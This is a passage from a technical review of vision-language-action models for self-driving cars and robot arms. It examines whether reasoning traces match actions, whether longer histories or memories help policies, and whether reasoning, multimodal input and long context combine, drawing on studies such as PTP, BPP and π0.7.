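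Wagner and colleagues argue that reasoning traces are more trustworthy for audits than people assume, because in most of their models the text describes better actions than the car takes. Such traces could help an engineer find out what a model has learned but fails to use. They are much less useful to an investigator, who needs to know why the car acted as it did. A sensible trace beside a bad path could even make the car's decision look better than it was.

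Another use is to compare the text with the path while the car is driving and raise an alarm when they disagree. With the Karlsruhe measure, the alarm would go off for Alpamayo 2 in 86% of rare scenarios. Following the text whenever the alarm went off would usually make matters worse, since the stated actions scored higher in only 38% of the cases with a difference. For AutoVLA, the same rule would help 86% of the time. A monitor would therefore need to be calibrated for each model and to tolerate some disagreement before raising an alarm. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that it also has to translate between two kinds of description, because the text refers to things in the scene, such as a stopped truck, and the path is only a list of coordinates.

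Timing also complicates the comparison, because a trace can describe a sensible general plan that is wrong for the next second or two. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* gives the example of a red light 20 metres ahead and a child who steps out 5 metres ahead. The light calls for gradual braking and the child for an immediate stop. The mismatch can occur in the paper's model because it doesn't reliably identify which of several causes should govern what the car does next.

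Developers could instead have a conventional controller carry out the stated actions, as the bicycle model does. Coherence then rises to between 0.88 and 1.00, and an auditor can trust that the car attempted the stated actions. However, the car also acts on any error in the text, as happened when Alpamayo 1.5 hit the pedestrian. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), guarantees about a car's behaviour still come mainly from rule-based systems outside the VLA, while training rewards only make consistency more likely.

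For models whose text isn't binding, an investigator can get better evidence by repeating the experiment: running the same model on the recorded images, first with its original trace and then with the relevant sentence changed, to see whether the path changes too. Nguyen and colleagues first reinserted each model's own text, which changed nothing, so they knew that the procedure itself didn't disturb the driving. An investigator could do the same only if the manufacturer had kept the text, the camera images, a record of the car's recent motion and the exact version of the model.

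## Whether a longer history or a richer prompt helps

A car can take a closed ramp if the only sign announcing the closure has already left the cameras' view, even when its model reasons well and its actions follow that reasoning. The argument's fourth premise is that longer context supplies missing facts like this one.

People use "long context" for three different things. The first is a longer raw history, where the model receives the unaltered camera images from the last few seconds or minutes. The second is a memory, a compressed version of that history, such as a few selected images, a written note or a vector. The third is task information included in the prompt, such as a video tour of a building, a manual or a demonstration of the job.

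A raw history keeps details that nobody knew would matter, such as how a mug slipped out of the gripper. But a car with six cameras recording ten frames a second collects 1,800 images in half a minute, and the model has to process them before it acts. A memory that stores only selected information can reach back much further. Ten minutes after the car passes a sign, the memory could still hold the fact that the next ramp is closed, but only if the system recognised the sign as worth keeping. That is hardest to guarantee in a situation that nobody anticipated. In a prompt, a person can tell a robot where a household keeps its mugs before the robot has opened any cupboards.

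Most of the research on history concerns robot arms, and much of it starts from the finding that policies given more history often do worse.

### Why more history can make a policy worse

The standard example of causal confusion comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). A network learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light almost perfectly indicates whether the driver is braking, and it is far easier to detect than a pedestrian, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It then scores very well on recordings it hasn't trained on. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the car has started braking, so the network never starts to brake. Covering the dashboard makes the network drive better, even though it removes information, because the network then has to use the view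 of the road.

Past camera frames can reveal past actions, as the dashboard light does. If the last few images show the car slowing down, the driver was braking a moment ago and probably still is. A policy that learns just to repeat its last action has the copycat problem. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds, at ten frames a second, and then moving off. Repeating the last action is right in 299 of the 300 predictions and wrong only when the driver releases the brake. The policy is therefore 99.7% accurate in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test the car never leaves the junction.

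The driving VLA in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* may have had a milder form of this tendency to copy previous actions, since its planned speed depended much more on its motion history than on the cameras. Copying does the most harm when something unexpected happens, because the right action then differs from the previous one.

### Too much use of past actions, or too little

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, checked whether newer policies still copy. They studied diffusion policies, which produce movements much as π0.7's action expert does. They recorded each policy's runs and trained a small network to predict every action from the one before it. They did the same with human demonstrations and compared the errors:

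predictability ratio = error on the demonstrations / error on the policy's runs.

If a policy copies its own past actions, its next action is easier to predict than a person's, which pushes the ratio above 1. Older policies that output a single best guess had ratios above 1. The diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.1 to 0.01, and Torne and colleagues conclude that these policies use past actions too little. The ratio can't quite establish that, because it would also fall if a policy's movements were jerkier than a person's.

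The proposed remedy, Past-Token Prediction (PTP), trains the policy to output the actions the robot has already taken along with the ones to come. To do this, the policy has to work out from its past observations what the robot did. At run time, the policy can also draft several plans and choose the one whose reconstructed past actions best match what the robot actually did. Drafting five plans instead of one raised success rates by about five percentage points on three difficult simulated tasks.

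Torne and colleagues then tested PTP on four physical tasks that a robot can't solve from the current image alone. The robot had to move a block to the opposite side, transfer exactly two scoops, replace one mug with another, and replace one roll of tape with another. Policies without history succeeded in 15% of trials on average, and policies with PTP in 70%. Policies that received the same history without PTP scored close to zero on three of the four tasks. They fumbled grasps and placements, whereas the policies without history replaced the wrong object or transferred the wrong number of scoops.

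### Keeping only the key moments

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If a grasp can hold or slip at each of ten moments, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and skilled demonstrators produce very few of those that contain slips. After a slip, the robot's history may be unlike anything in training even if the current scene looks ordinary. Errors then compound through the policy's record of the past as well as through the robot's current position.

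One test used a simulated robot that types the code 1112134 on buttons whose positions change in every episode. The robot has to know how many digits it has already entered, because the first three are the same. An extra training objective rewarded a history-based policy for extracting the correct count. This improved the count on human demonstrations that the policy hadn't seen. On the policy's own runs, however, the accuracy of the count fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate at typing the code fell from 56% to 19%, which an evaluation on recorded data would not have revealed.

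Big Picture Policies (BPP) replaces the full history with a handful of key frames. About once a second, it gives a VLM the wrist-camera image and a yes-or-no question written for the task, such as whether the robot has just opened a drawer. The policy receives the current images plus one image for each time the answer changed from no to yes. Two runs that differ in hundreds of irrelevant frames can therefore give the policy similar inputs. The VLM takes three to five seconds to answer, so key frames from the most recent three seconds are withheld during training too.

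Sobol Mark and colleagues compared four policies on a two-armed robot:

| Task | Current images only | Plain history | PTP | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search six drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap a mug in a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort three stacked pieces, then rebuild the stack | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
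| Average | 14% | 13% | 32% | 54% |

The paper's headline result, nearly 70% higher success than PTP, is a relative increase equal to 22 percentage points. Some individual results rest on few trials. The drawer results, for example, are consistent with as few as nine trials per policy. If there were nine, BPP found and delivered the key three times and the policy without history did so once.

PTP seems to help when past movements show how far the task has progressed. In the stacking puzzle, the arm's past positions show which pieces it has moved. But the arm pulls back from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so reconstructing the movement doesn't show which happened. BPP keeps an image of the open drawer. Its robot retried more reliably after failed grasps and didn't search the same drawer twice, which is the kind of benefit the fourth premise predicts.

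BPP sometimes failed because the robot dropped the key inside a drawer, which never happened in the demonstrations. A record of the drop is little help to a policy that was not trained to recover from one. The VLM also made occasional mistakes. For example, it counted an empty-handed drop as a successful scoop, and the robot then pressed the button too early. A person also has to write the questions for each task, which requires knowing in advance which events are worth remembering.

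If missing histories are the problem, more demonstrations should help, and on the mug task they eventually did. Performance with plain history got worse as the team first added demonstrations, possibly because these brought in more varied behaviour, but with enough of them it caught up with BPP.

### Plain history with a different architecture

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (June 2026), Agarwal, Wei and colleagues at MIT found that simply lengthening the history is less brittle than earlier papers had claimed, if the architecture suits it. They trained nearly 200 policies on five simulated tasks, with three amounts of data for each task and histories of one to 80 observations.

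The architecture matters because it determines how the network that generates the actions uses the history. A common method, FiLM, joins all the past observations into one long vector and uses it to rescale the network's internal values. Cross-attention keeps each moment separate, so the network can give more weight to some moments than to others. The two methods did about equally well with short histories, but cross-attention did better with long histories and few demonstrations. The gap shrank as the MIT team added data. The transformer design that Torne and colleagues had used often failed outright in the MIT tests, even after the team enlarged it.

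Two of the tasks show what goes wrong. In push-and-return, the robot pushes a block to the centre of the table, moves its arm to a neutral position, and pushes the block back to the side it came from. Grasp-and-return is the same except that the robot picks the object up. By the time the arm is in the neutral position, nothing in view reveals where the object started. Agarwal and colleagues split the success rate into two factors:

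success rate = share of trials where the object reaches either side × share of those where it is the correct side.

Policies with long histories usually failed because they pushed poorly. They almost always chose the correct side when they returned the block. For example, a robot that returns the block in half of its trials and picks the correct side in 90% of those has a success rate of 45%, and nearly all of its failures come from poor pushing. With 24 demonstrations of push-and-return, policies with long histories often failed to return the block, although policies with short histories pushed it well. With 48 or 96 demonstrations, long histories improved performance as expected. Grasping tolerates more error, and 12 demonstrations were enough for reasonable results.

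So when data are scarce, a long history harms mainly motor skill. This fits the fumbled grasps that Torne and colleagues saw in their policies with plain history. A low score on a memory task therefore isn't good evidence of poor memory.

Short histories can also hurt motor skill. In the grasp-and-return task, the robot's grip looks the same whether it is carrying the object to the centre or back. Policies given only four observations switched between the two plans, and the resulting jitter led to collisions and failed grasps.

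The MIT study also contains a clear case in which error on recorded data was a misleading measure of performance. On a task called square, policies that used FiLM and learned from 50 demonstrations made smaller errors on unseen demonstrations as their histories grew longer, but succeeded at the task less often.

On a physical robot, the team repeated the marshmallow task with a plain history of 92 observations and 100 demonstrations. The policy did well in 20 trials, whereas the plain-history policy in the BPP paper succeeded 25% of the time. The robots and surroundings were different, so this result doesn't clearly overturn the earlier one. In the simulated tasks, the team trained each policy only once, tested up to 13 saved versions of it and reported the best, so all the success rates are somewhat inflated. That shouldn't obviously favour long histories over short ones.

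The MIT tests made the explanation for PTP's results less certain. All of the MIT team's policies with plain history already predicted past actions, because the original diffusion policy code does so, and some of them still failed. Torne and colleagues had also trained the image encoder on short histories and then frozen it, which they regarded as a way to save memory. In the MIT tests, freezing the encoder contributed to success on most tasks, so it may account for part of PTP's apparent benefit. But Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing the encoder did considerable harm, and nobody has yet reconciled the two results.

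The BPP and MIT teams both found that policies using plain history improve greatly with more data, and they differ mainly on how much data is needed. For developers who can't collect more, the MIT team suggests training one policy on histories of many different lengths. With the smallest datasets, this raised success rates to 1.25 to 2 times those of the best plain policy with a long history.

### Written and learned memories

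A robot that tidies a kitchen for a quarter of an hour can't keep every image, whatever its architecture. In Physical Intelligence's MEM (multi-scale embodied memory, 2026), a video encoder processes recent camera frames, while a VLM maintains a written summary of older events and uses it to give the policy its next subtask. π0.7 uses this system. The division makes sense because a robot that has just lost its grip needs to know exactly how the object slipped, but ten minutes later it may only need to know that the plates are in the cupboard. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this approach needs extensive pretraining, which most laboratories can't do. Text also loses detail. If the summary records only that a cube is in "the drawer", the robot can't determine which of three identical drawers to open.

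Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Models*, use VLMs only during training. One VLM marks the important moments in the demonstrations, such as a cube going into a drawer, and another marks where the relevant objects are in those images. The team then trains a memory network to compress the whole history into a compact code. A second network has to reconstruct the marked image patches from that code, so the memory network has to retain what the VLMs marked as important. The team then freezes the memory network and trains a policy on its output. A planning cycle takes 49 milliseconds, compared with 200 for a key-frame policy and 41 for a policy without memory.

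The four test tasks were to drop exactly five cubes into a bowl that hides them, open the drawer in which another robot had put a cube, lift a bar while keeping it level, and, on a physical robot, divide cubes evenly between two boxes. The learned memory averaged 91.5% and the key-frame policy 66.8%. In the drawer and bar tasks, all of the key-frame policy's failures were control failures. For instance, the robot went to the correct drawer but then missed the handle or froze while pulling.

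Dashora and colleagues suspect that extra images in the context make a policy's movements less reliable, which agrees with the MIT result. They also found that a key-frame policy did worse when the key frames in training always came at exactly the right moment than when the team shifted them randomly by a moderate amount. In the same experiment, a key-frame policy scored about 96% when it received perfectly chosen frames at run time, so much of its disadvantage may come from the VLM's mistakes at run time, and a better VLM might remove it. The team also used its own version of the key-frame idea, which Sobol Mark and colleagues might have tuned differently.

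### Remembering in a familiar room

Nearly all of these robot experiments test memory in familiar conditions. The trials use the same job and setting as the demonstrations, and they are difficult because the robot must remember something it can no longer see. The only unfamiliar situations arise when the policy's own mistakes produce histories missing from the demonstrations. None of the teams compared short histories with long ones after moving the camera or replacing the mug with a kind absent from the demonstrations.

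A longer history may make a policy more sensitive to changes in the background, though this is untested. New wallpaper changes one input image for a policy that uses only the current frame, but sixteen for a policy with a sixteen-frame history. A compressed memory might be safer because a network that stores only the relevant objects, such as a drawer and a cube, would keep less of the background, but this is also untested.

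The level-bar task comes closest to showing the benefit claimed in the fourth premise. The camera can't show where the bar's centre of mass is, so the robot first lifts the bar in the middle and uses the tilt to choose where to grip on the second attempt. As with a carrot that is heavier than it looks, the difference is hidden, and only the history contains evidence of it. However, the demonstrations showed this exact routine, so the policy had learned a procedure for finding out one particular fact. There is no evidence that it would investigate an unfamiliar object in a similar way.

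Walking robots have used history this way for longer. Agarwal and colleagues describe a design in which a slow module estimates the robot's current conditions from a long history and passes the estimate to a fast controller. Such robots usually learn by reinforcement learning, so they train on their own mistakes, and the histories they encounter in use are more like those they saw in training. Their histories also tend to consist of joint readings instead of images, which leaves less irrelevant detail for the policy to rely on. Even for walking robots, the evidence is mixed. One team found that a policy with memory adapted better to a physical robot's dynamics, while another got its best results without history.

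### A few seconds of road

The histories described as "long" in driving are often very short. *VLG-Drive* directly tests the effect of history length on its planner, which combines a VLM with a geometry model. The geometry model received images from one to four moments, depending on the version, while the VLM always received only the current images. The team scored each version from ordinary starting positions and from positions away from the recorded path.

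| Moments in the history | Ordinary starts | Displaced starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.30 | 28.68 |
| 2 | 87.85 | 30.68 |
| 3 | 88.27 | 31.78 |
| 4 | 88.27 | 30.52 |

The displaced starts test the car under unfamiliar conditions like those its own steering errors create. Most of the gain comes from the second moment, which shows how things are moving and how far away they are. Adding a fourth moment made no difference from ordinary starts but lowered the score by 1.26 points from displaced ones. This is consistent with extra history being harmful only when it doesn't resemble the recordings. The loss is larger than the spread between three training runs of the three-moment version, which scored from 31.39 to 31.81. But the team trained the four-moment version only once, so the result needs to be replicated.

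The VLM's prompt also contained a written record of the car's recent motion. Retraining the planner without that record left its score from displaced starts almost unchanged, at 31.84, so this planner doesn't seem to depend on copying its past motion.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, varied the history in a task that depends on noticing a clue. For example, when a car ahead brakes for no visible reason, the model has to infer that there may be an obstacle beyond it. The researchers fine-tuned VLMs on such scenes and had another VLM grade the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

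| History | Names the hidden hazard | Understands the scene | Avoids unsupported hazards | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.444 | 0.402 | 0.107 | 1.64 s |
| 2 seconds | 0.389 | 0.483 | 0.261 | 2.35 s |
| 3 seconds | 0.363 | 0.447 | 0.103 | 3.15 s |

One second of history was best for naming the hazard, and two seconds was best for understanding the scene and not inventing dangers. A smaller VLM did best with the same lengths of history on all three scores. However, there were only about 78 test scenes, and the margin of error on the hazard scores is around 0.1, so the differences in naming the hazard may be chance. Most of the dataset's clues also appear within two seconds of the hazard, so it can't show whether a longer history would help in other cases, such as when the car passed a ramp-closure sign 20 seconds earlier.

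Delay is a more immediate obstacle. The hazard becomes visible a median of 1.63 seconds after the clue. With two seconds of history, the larger model takes 2.35 seconds to answer, by which time the hazard would usually be visible.

In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs to use five seconds of past images to describe how a street scene would look some seconds later. Using ten seconds of images did not improve the results and took much more computation. They also found that the models that best understood present scenes weren't always the best at predicting future ones.

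Adding frames to the context doesn't guarantee that a model uses their order. In *Mind the Temporal Gap*, Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026) gave six open video-language models short simulated clips of a car and asked whether it was driving forwards or backwards. All six answered "forwards" for all 200 clips of reversing. Most of the models also heavily favoured one answer when choosing between left and right, or between speeding up and slowing down. A small set of real videos gave similar results.

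The models probably contained the information. A simple classifier attached to Qwen3-VL's processed images distinguished forwards from backwards 97.5% of the time, and brief fine-tuning raised the model's own accuracy to 100%. Sreeram and colleagues didn't check whether a single frame would have been enough, so the classifier may have relied on something other than motion. The models are also fairly small and not specially trained for driving, and a VLA trained on thousands of hours of driving may do better. The result still undermines the assumption that a VLM can follow movement just because it accepts video.

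### Tours, manuals and examples

Information in a prompt avoids some of the problems with history, because a person has already selected what matters. An early example is Mobility VLA, a navigation system that Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Someone first records a video tour of a building. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a VLM with an unusually long context, then receives the whole tour and a request, which can include an image. For example, a user might hold up a plastic bin and ask where to return it. The VLM picks the tour frame that best matches the destination, and a separate navigation program guides the robot there using a map built from the same video.

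In this way, the robot can find its place in a building that was absent from the VLM's training data, so the task tests whether context can supply missing facts. It requires very little new movement, since driving down one corridor is much like driving down another. Similarly, a robot could learn from a manual that an air fryer's basket has a release button, but not the feel of how hard to pull.

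Demonstrations in the prompt are also supposed to teach the model the skill. Language models often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Sreeram and colleagues tried this by showing each model one labelled clip of each motion before the question. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 56% to 77% at telling speeding up from slowing down, and from 60% to 73% at telling left from right, but stayed at 50% at telling forwards from backwards. The older Qwen2.5-VL hardly improved on any of these tasks. When the researchers also explained how to reason from changes in the background, Qwen3-VL's two improved scores fell to 69% and 61%.

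That experiment requires a one-word answer, whereas a robot has to turn an example into movements. StellaVLA almost always failed at VLA-Arena's harder long sequences, even with a demonstration in its prompt, but a box around the right object doubled GTA-VLA's success rate with unseen objects. The box only shows the policy which object to act on, and the policy can already make the movement that goes with it. A demonstration of a long task contains far more information, but the policy has to identify which parts still apply when the objects are in different places.

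## Whether reasoning, multimodal input and long context work better together

A car can use a closure sign that has left its cameras' view only if it keeps the sign in memory and can work out what it means. The argument's fifth premise, which generalises from cases like this one, is that the benefits of reasoning, multimodal input and longer context should add up.

### What an interaction is

The claim that reasoning, multimodal input and long context work better together can mean simply that a model with several of them does better than a model with only one. A stronger version is that they also make each other more useful. Statisticians call this an interaction, and measure it as the amount by which the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains.

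Take an invented example. A robot completes an unfamiliar task in 40% of trials with neither reasoning nor a history of past observations, 50% with reasoning alone, 45% with history alone and 70% with both. The separate gains are 10 and 5 points, so simple addition predicts 55%. The interaction is

70 − 50 − 45 + 40 = 15 points.

If the robot had succeeded in 52% of trials with both, the interaction would be −3 points, but the combination would still beat either one alone.

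Positive interactions are likely when several things must all go right. Suppose a robot must choose the right drawer and then open it, and each step independently succeeds half the time, so the robot succeeds in 25% of trials. Raising either step's success rate to 80% lifts the overall rate to 40%. Raising both lifts it to 64%, nine points more than adding the two separate gains would give. Ingredients that fix the same fault tend to interact negatively, because the second has little left to fix. For example, a written instruction to grasp the fridge handle and a picture of the gripper on the handle may fix the same fault.

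Reasoning, multimodal input and long context can each be present or absent, which gives eight versions of a model. A team needs all eight to separate the three individual effects, the three pairwise interactions and any effect that appears only when all three are present. To find out whether the combination helps more in new situations than in familiar ones, the team also has to test every version in both.

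Most papers instead remove one ingredient at a time from the finished system. This takes only four versions, but it counts interactions more than once. In the invented example, removing reasoning lowers performance by 25 points and removing history lowers it by 20, a total of 45, although the two together added only 30.

Interactions also take many trials to measure, because chance errors in all four success rates add to the uncertainty. With 50 trials per version, the 15-point interaction in the example would have a margin of error of about 27 points. Reducing that margin to 15 points would take about 160 trials per version.

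No published study appears to have run all eight versions of a driving or robot model, even in familiar conditions.

### Partial comparisons on robots

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. The Google DeepMind study examined a system in which a VLM plans and a VLA moves two robot arms. Every few seconds, the VLM observes the scene and sends the VLA a short command. The team worked mostly in simulation and changed one part of the system at a time, running 1,000 trials for each setting and type of task.

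Their results allow a rough comparison between reasoning and richer input. The richer input was a written description of the scene, including simulator data on which objects were touching. The table shows success rates on long tasks, such as putting three cubes into one cup.

| | Image only | Image and description |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 40.6% | 47.0% |
| Thinking on | 38.8% | 52.4% |

Thinking added five points when the planner had the description and nothing when it didn't, an interaction of about seven points. But the version with neither thinking nor the description also lacked the short memory that the others had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the interaction. The paper also reports two scores for what should be the same standard system, 52.4% and 58.2%, a difference nearly as large as the interaction. On tasks with indirect instructions, such as putting the sourest fruit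 in a bowl, the interaction was −2 points.

Giving the planner a longer record of the current trial made almost no difference. A VLM's notes on ten earlier attempts at the same task did help, but by then the task was no longer new to the system. With indirect instructions, the notes raised success from 72.6% to 80.3%, and a detector that told the planner when a command was complete raised it to 80.9%. The team's best system used both and also scored 80.9%, so adding the notes gave no improvement over the detector alone.

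*ActMem* (Dong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests three of the four versions of a policy needed for a full comparison of reasoning and history. The full policy watches a video of the task so far, infers the current subtask, and passes the internal values behind that inference to the action expert. On 26 simulated tasks that require memory, it succeeded in 52.3% of trials. It succeeded in 17.7% without the history, and in 38.8% when the action expert received the raw history instead of the inference.

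The version with both reasoning and a history succeeded in 52.3% of trials, and the versions with only one of them succeeded in 17.7% and 38.8%. The team didn't report a version with neither. If it would succeed in more than 4.2% of trials, the gain from adding both is larger than the sum of the gains from adding each alone. It probably would, because π0.5, which has no memory, scored 21.5% on the same benchmark. This is fairly good evidence that reasoning makes a history more useful. The task of pulling a set number of tissues from a box shows why. No single image shows how many tissues the robot has already pulled, so the policy has to infer the count from many images. However, the benchmark tests memory, not performance in unfamiliar conditions.

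Two other papers combine written reasoning with generated pictures of the near future. In *ThinkingVLA* (2026), a physical robot scored 69.0% with the text plan alone and 67.0% with the pictures alone. With both, it did 25 to 40 points better than with either alone on long tasks, but every version scored 90% on a single-step task, hanging up a cup. The model in *HALO* (2026) also did best with both, particularly on hard tasks. The drawer example gives reason to expect larger gains on long tasks, because more steps must all go right.

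### What π0.7 receives

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, is the most ambitious public attempt to combine memory, step-by-step planning and goal images in one robot policy. In their paper on the model, Ai and colleagues point out that earlier work had developed these separately.

| Part of the prompt | Content | Source when the robot acts |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask text | The next step, such as "pick up the peeler" | A planning model of the same design, or a person |
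| Subgoal images | How the scene should look a few seconds later, from up to three cameras | An image generator with 14 billion parameters |
| Quality labels | Speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot makes a mistake | Settings that request fast, faultless work |
| History | Up to six frames per camera, compressed to the size of one | The robot's cameras |

The training data includes clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts and recordings of earlier models, and a policy that imitates them all without distinction learns a blend of good and bad technique. With quality labels, the policy can learn how an attempt rated 2 differs from one rated 5, and the developers then always ask for a 5. The speed label is the length of the whole attempt in control steps, so 8,000 means 160 seconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second.

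The image generator starts from a model trained on web images and video. It receives the current camera images and the subtask text, and draws the scene as it should look when the subtask is finished. It makes new pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the subtask changes. These pictures give general knowledge a second way to influence the robot's actions, since the generator may be able to draw an open air fryer even if the policy's training data contains very few examples of one.

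π0.7 contains little reasoning in the sense of Alpamayo's traces. The planning model names the next step but doesn't write out why it chose it. The results therefore bear more on multimodal input and context than on reasoning.

### π0.7 in new situations

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They used 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying up or cleaning a spill. π0.7 followed a significantly larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6. The researchers say the breadth of their training data makes it difficult to quantify how novel the instructions were.

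To test π0.7, the researchers wrote some deliberately unusual instructions. π0.7 and its predecessors could all follow ordinary instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did better when asked for the object one would use to eat soup, or for the fruit on the largest plate. Subgoal images improved its results further.

In another test, the robot had to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In the data, rubbish goes into a bin, dishes go into a tub, and food moves from the fridge to the microwave. The robot was told to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub, and to move food from the microwave to the fridge. Policies on LIBERO typically failed this kind of test, fetching the soup whatever the instruction. π0.7 did far better than the earlier models, although it needed the subgoal images to succeed at the microwave-to-fridge task.

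When the team told the robot only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed just part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and better still with subgoal images. The team then trained the planning model on the coaching instructions, without recording any new movements. After that, the robot could do the task on its own about as well as it had with a person coaching it.

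The training data included a few air-fryer recordings, so the movements weren't wholly unfamiliar. The coaching matters more for the fifth premise, because it means that a person planned the new sequence of steps that π0.7 carried out.

The team tested π0.7 on a new pairing of robot and task by having it fold shirts with heavy industrial arms, for which they had no folding data. With subgoal images, it succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, controlling the same arms remotely, succeeded in 80.6%. They had folded shirts with the smaller robot but never with this one, and each had three attempts with no practice beforehand.

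Thirty attempts can't produce a rate of exactly 80.6%, but the true figure must be close. A success rate of 80% in 30 trials has a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%, so the robot and the operators could still differ considerably. The operators' rate also comes from first attempts with awkward equipment, so it doesn't measure how well people fold shirts.

Operators of the smaller robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. This difference is more informative than the matching percentages because it shows that π0.7 adapted the skill to the new robot instead of replaying recorded movements.

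Ai and colleagues give success rates that are often above 90% for familiar tasks and 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of robot and task.

### What the comparisons isolate

The paper's clearest interaction is between quality labels and training data. The team trained eight models, one with labels and one without on each of four datasets: the best 30%, 50% and 80% of its laundry demonstrations, and the full set. The models with labels kept improving as the team added worse demonstrations, while the extra data could make the models without labels worse. The labels evidently made the poorer data useful, but folding T-shirts and shorts was a familiar task, so this experiment doesn't show that combining labels with poorer data helps in new situations.

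Two further comparisons also used familiar tasks, such as making espresso and building boxes. Removing either the labels or the recordings of earlier models performing tasks reduced performance on all of the tasks tested, with the largest effect on the number of successes per hour.

The team ran the same trained model with and without subgoal images, which comes closest to testing one ingredient on its own in new situations. The images helped with unusual instructions, the microwave, the coached appliances and the shirts. They made little difference to short new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping headphones. Perhaps images help most when the instruction doesn't specify the movement, or when common actions in the training data favour the wrong one. But the image generator has almost three times as many parameters as π0.7 and was separately trained on web data,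 so the benefit may come from using a second, larger model rather than from the picture format.

A better prompt can't replace varied robot data. Removing the most varied 20% of the data hurt performance on short new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. The paper's explanation is that better prompts and varied data make each other more useful.

Nobody has published a test of π0.7 on new tasks without its history, or one that compares all four combinations of history and subgoal images. Comparisons with π0.5 and π0.6 can't separate the causes, because the data, labels, history and subgoal images all change together. π0.7's design would make a proper test unusually easy. During training, the developers left the subgoal images out of 75% of examples and the history out of 30%, so the model was trained to act without either one. A team could therefore test every combination without training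 a new model for each.

### A separate model that plans

Google DeepMind uses a separate VLM, which it calls an orchestrator, to plan long tasks for its VLA. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports tests of this setup on eight long tasks in environments it describes as out-of-distribution. Some required a web search, and others required the robot to memorise an arrangement of objects and restore it later.

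With thinking on, the VLA alone achieved progress scores of up to 44%. Adding Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM specialised in reasoning about the physical world, as an orchestrator often raised scores to nearly 80%. The orchestrator added planning, world knowledge and a larger model all at once, so this large gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

The team also replaced that orchestrator with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose VLM, and kept the same VLA. The table shows how often subtasks failed and why.

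| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash plans | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended the subtask too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to carry out the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans. The VLA itself also failed less often, although both systems used the same model. This may be because clearer instructions are easier to carry out, which would be a positive interaction between planning and control, but a difference of four points could also be chance.

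The successor, Gemini Robotics 2, came out in July 2026. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it can control an entire humanoid robot, and that its orchestrator can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Parada also writes that the arrangement lets robots generalise to novel situations and goals. The announcement contains no success rates, so it can't show how much better the new system handles novel situations and goals.

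Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, however, lists a limited ability to generalise to out-of-distribution tasks among the known limitations. The model does learn quickly from new recordings, usually fewer than 200 examples according to Parada. After further training on a type of robot that was new to it, it reached a success rate of 75.6%, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor. On another new robot, the figures were 53.3% and 6.7%. But a car approaching an unexpected closure has no time to collect new recordings. The limitation applies to the small model and may be less severe in the larger one.

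### Combining the ingredients in a car

Combining reasoning, multimodal input and long context is harder in a car, partly because each extra camera adds images for every moment of the history. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car with four cameras that each record ten images a second, at 200 tokens per image. A history of 0.4 seconds takes 3,200 tokens, and one of four seconds takes 32,000. Because the model compares every token with every other, the longer history requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

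Yan and colleagues use the model's reasoning as its memory. While planning, the model writes a short note about objects that may matter later, and the note becomes part of its next prompt. At an all-way stop, for example, it can record which car arrived first. A few sentences can then cover about ten seconds, which would otherwise take at least 100 images from a single camera. Yan and colleagues report better driving and better answers to questions about the scene. However, they built the system on a version of Alpamayo 2 that focuses on a single camera, and their training and test clips come from the same dataset. They therefore did not test the combination of reasoning and memory with several cameras or under a deliberate distribution shift.

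*Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) reports a complete two-by-two comparison, but only of two kinds of memory. A VLM answered 72.16% of multiple-choice driving questions correctly without memory, 75.20% with long-term memory, 76.91% with short-term memory and 79.09% with both. The interaction is −0.86 points, meaning that the combined gain is slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. This is enough to support the weaker version of the premise for answering questions, but not for driving.

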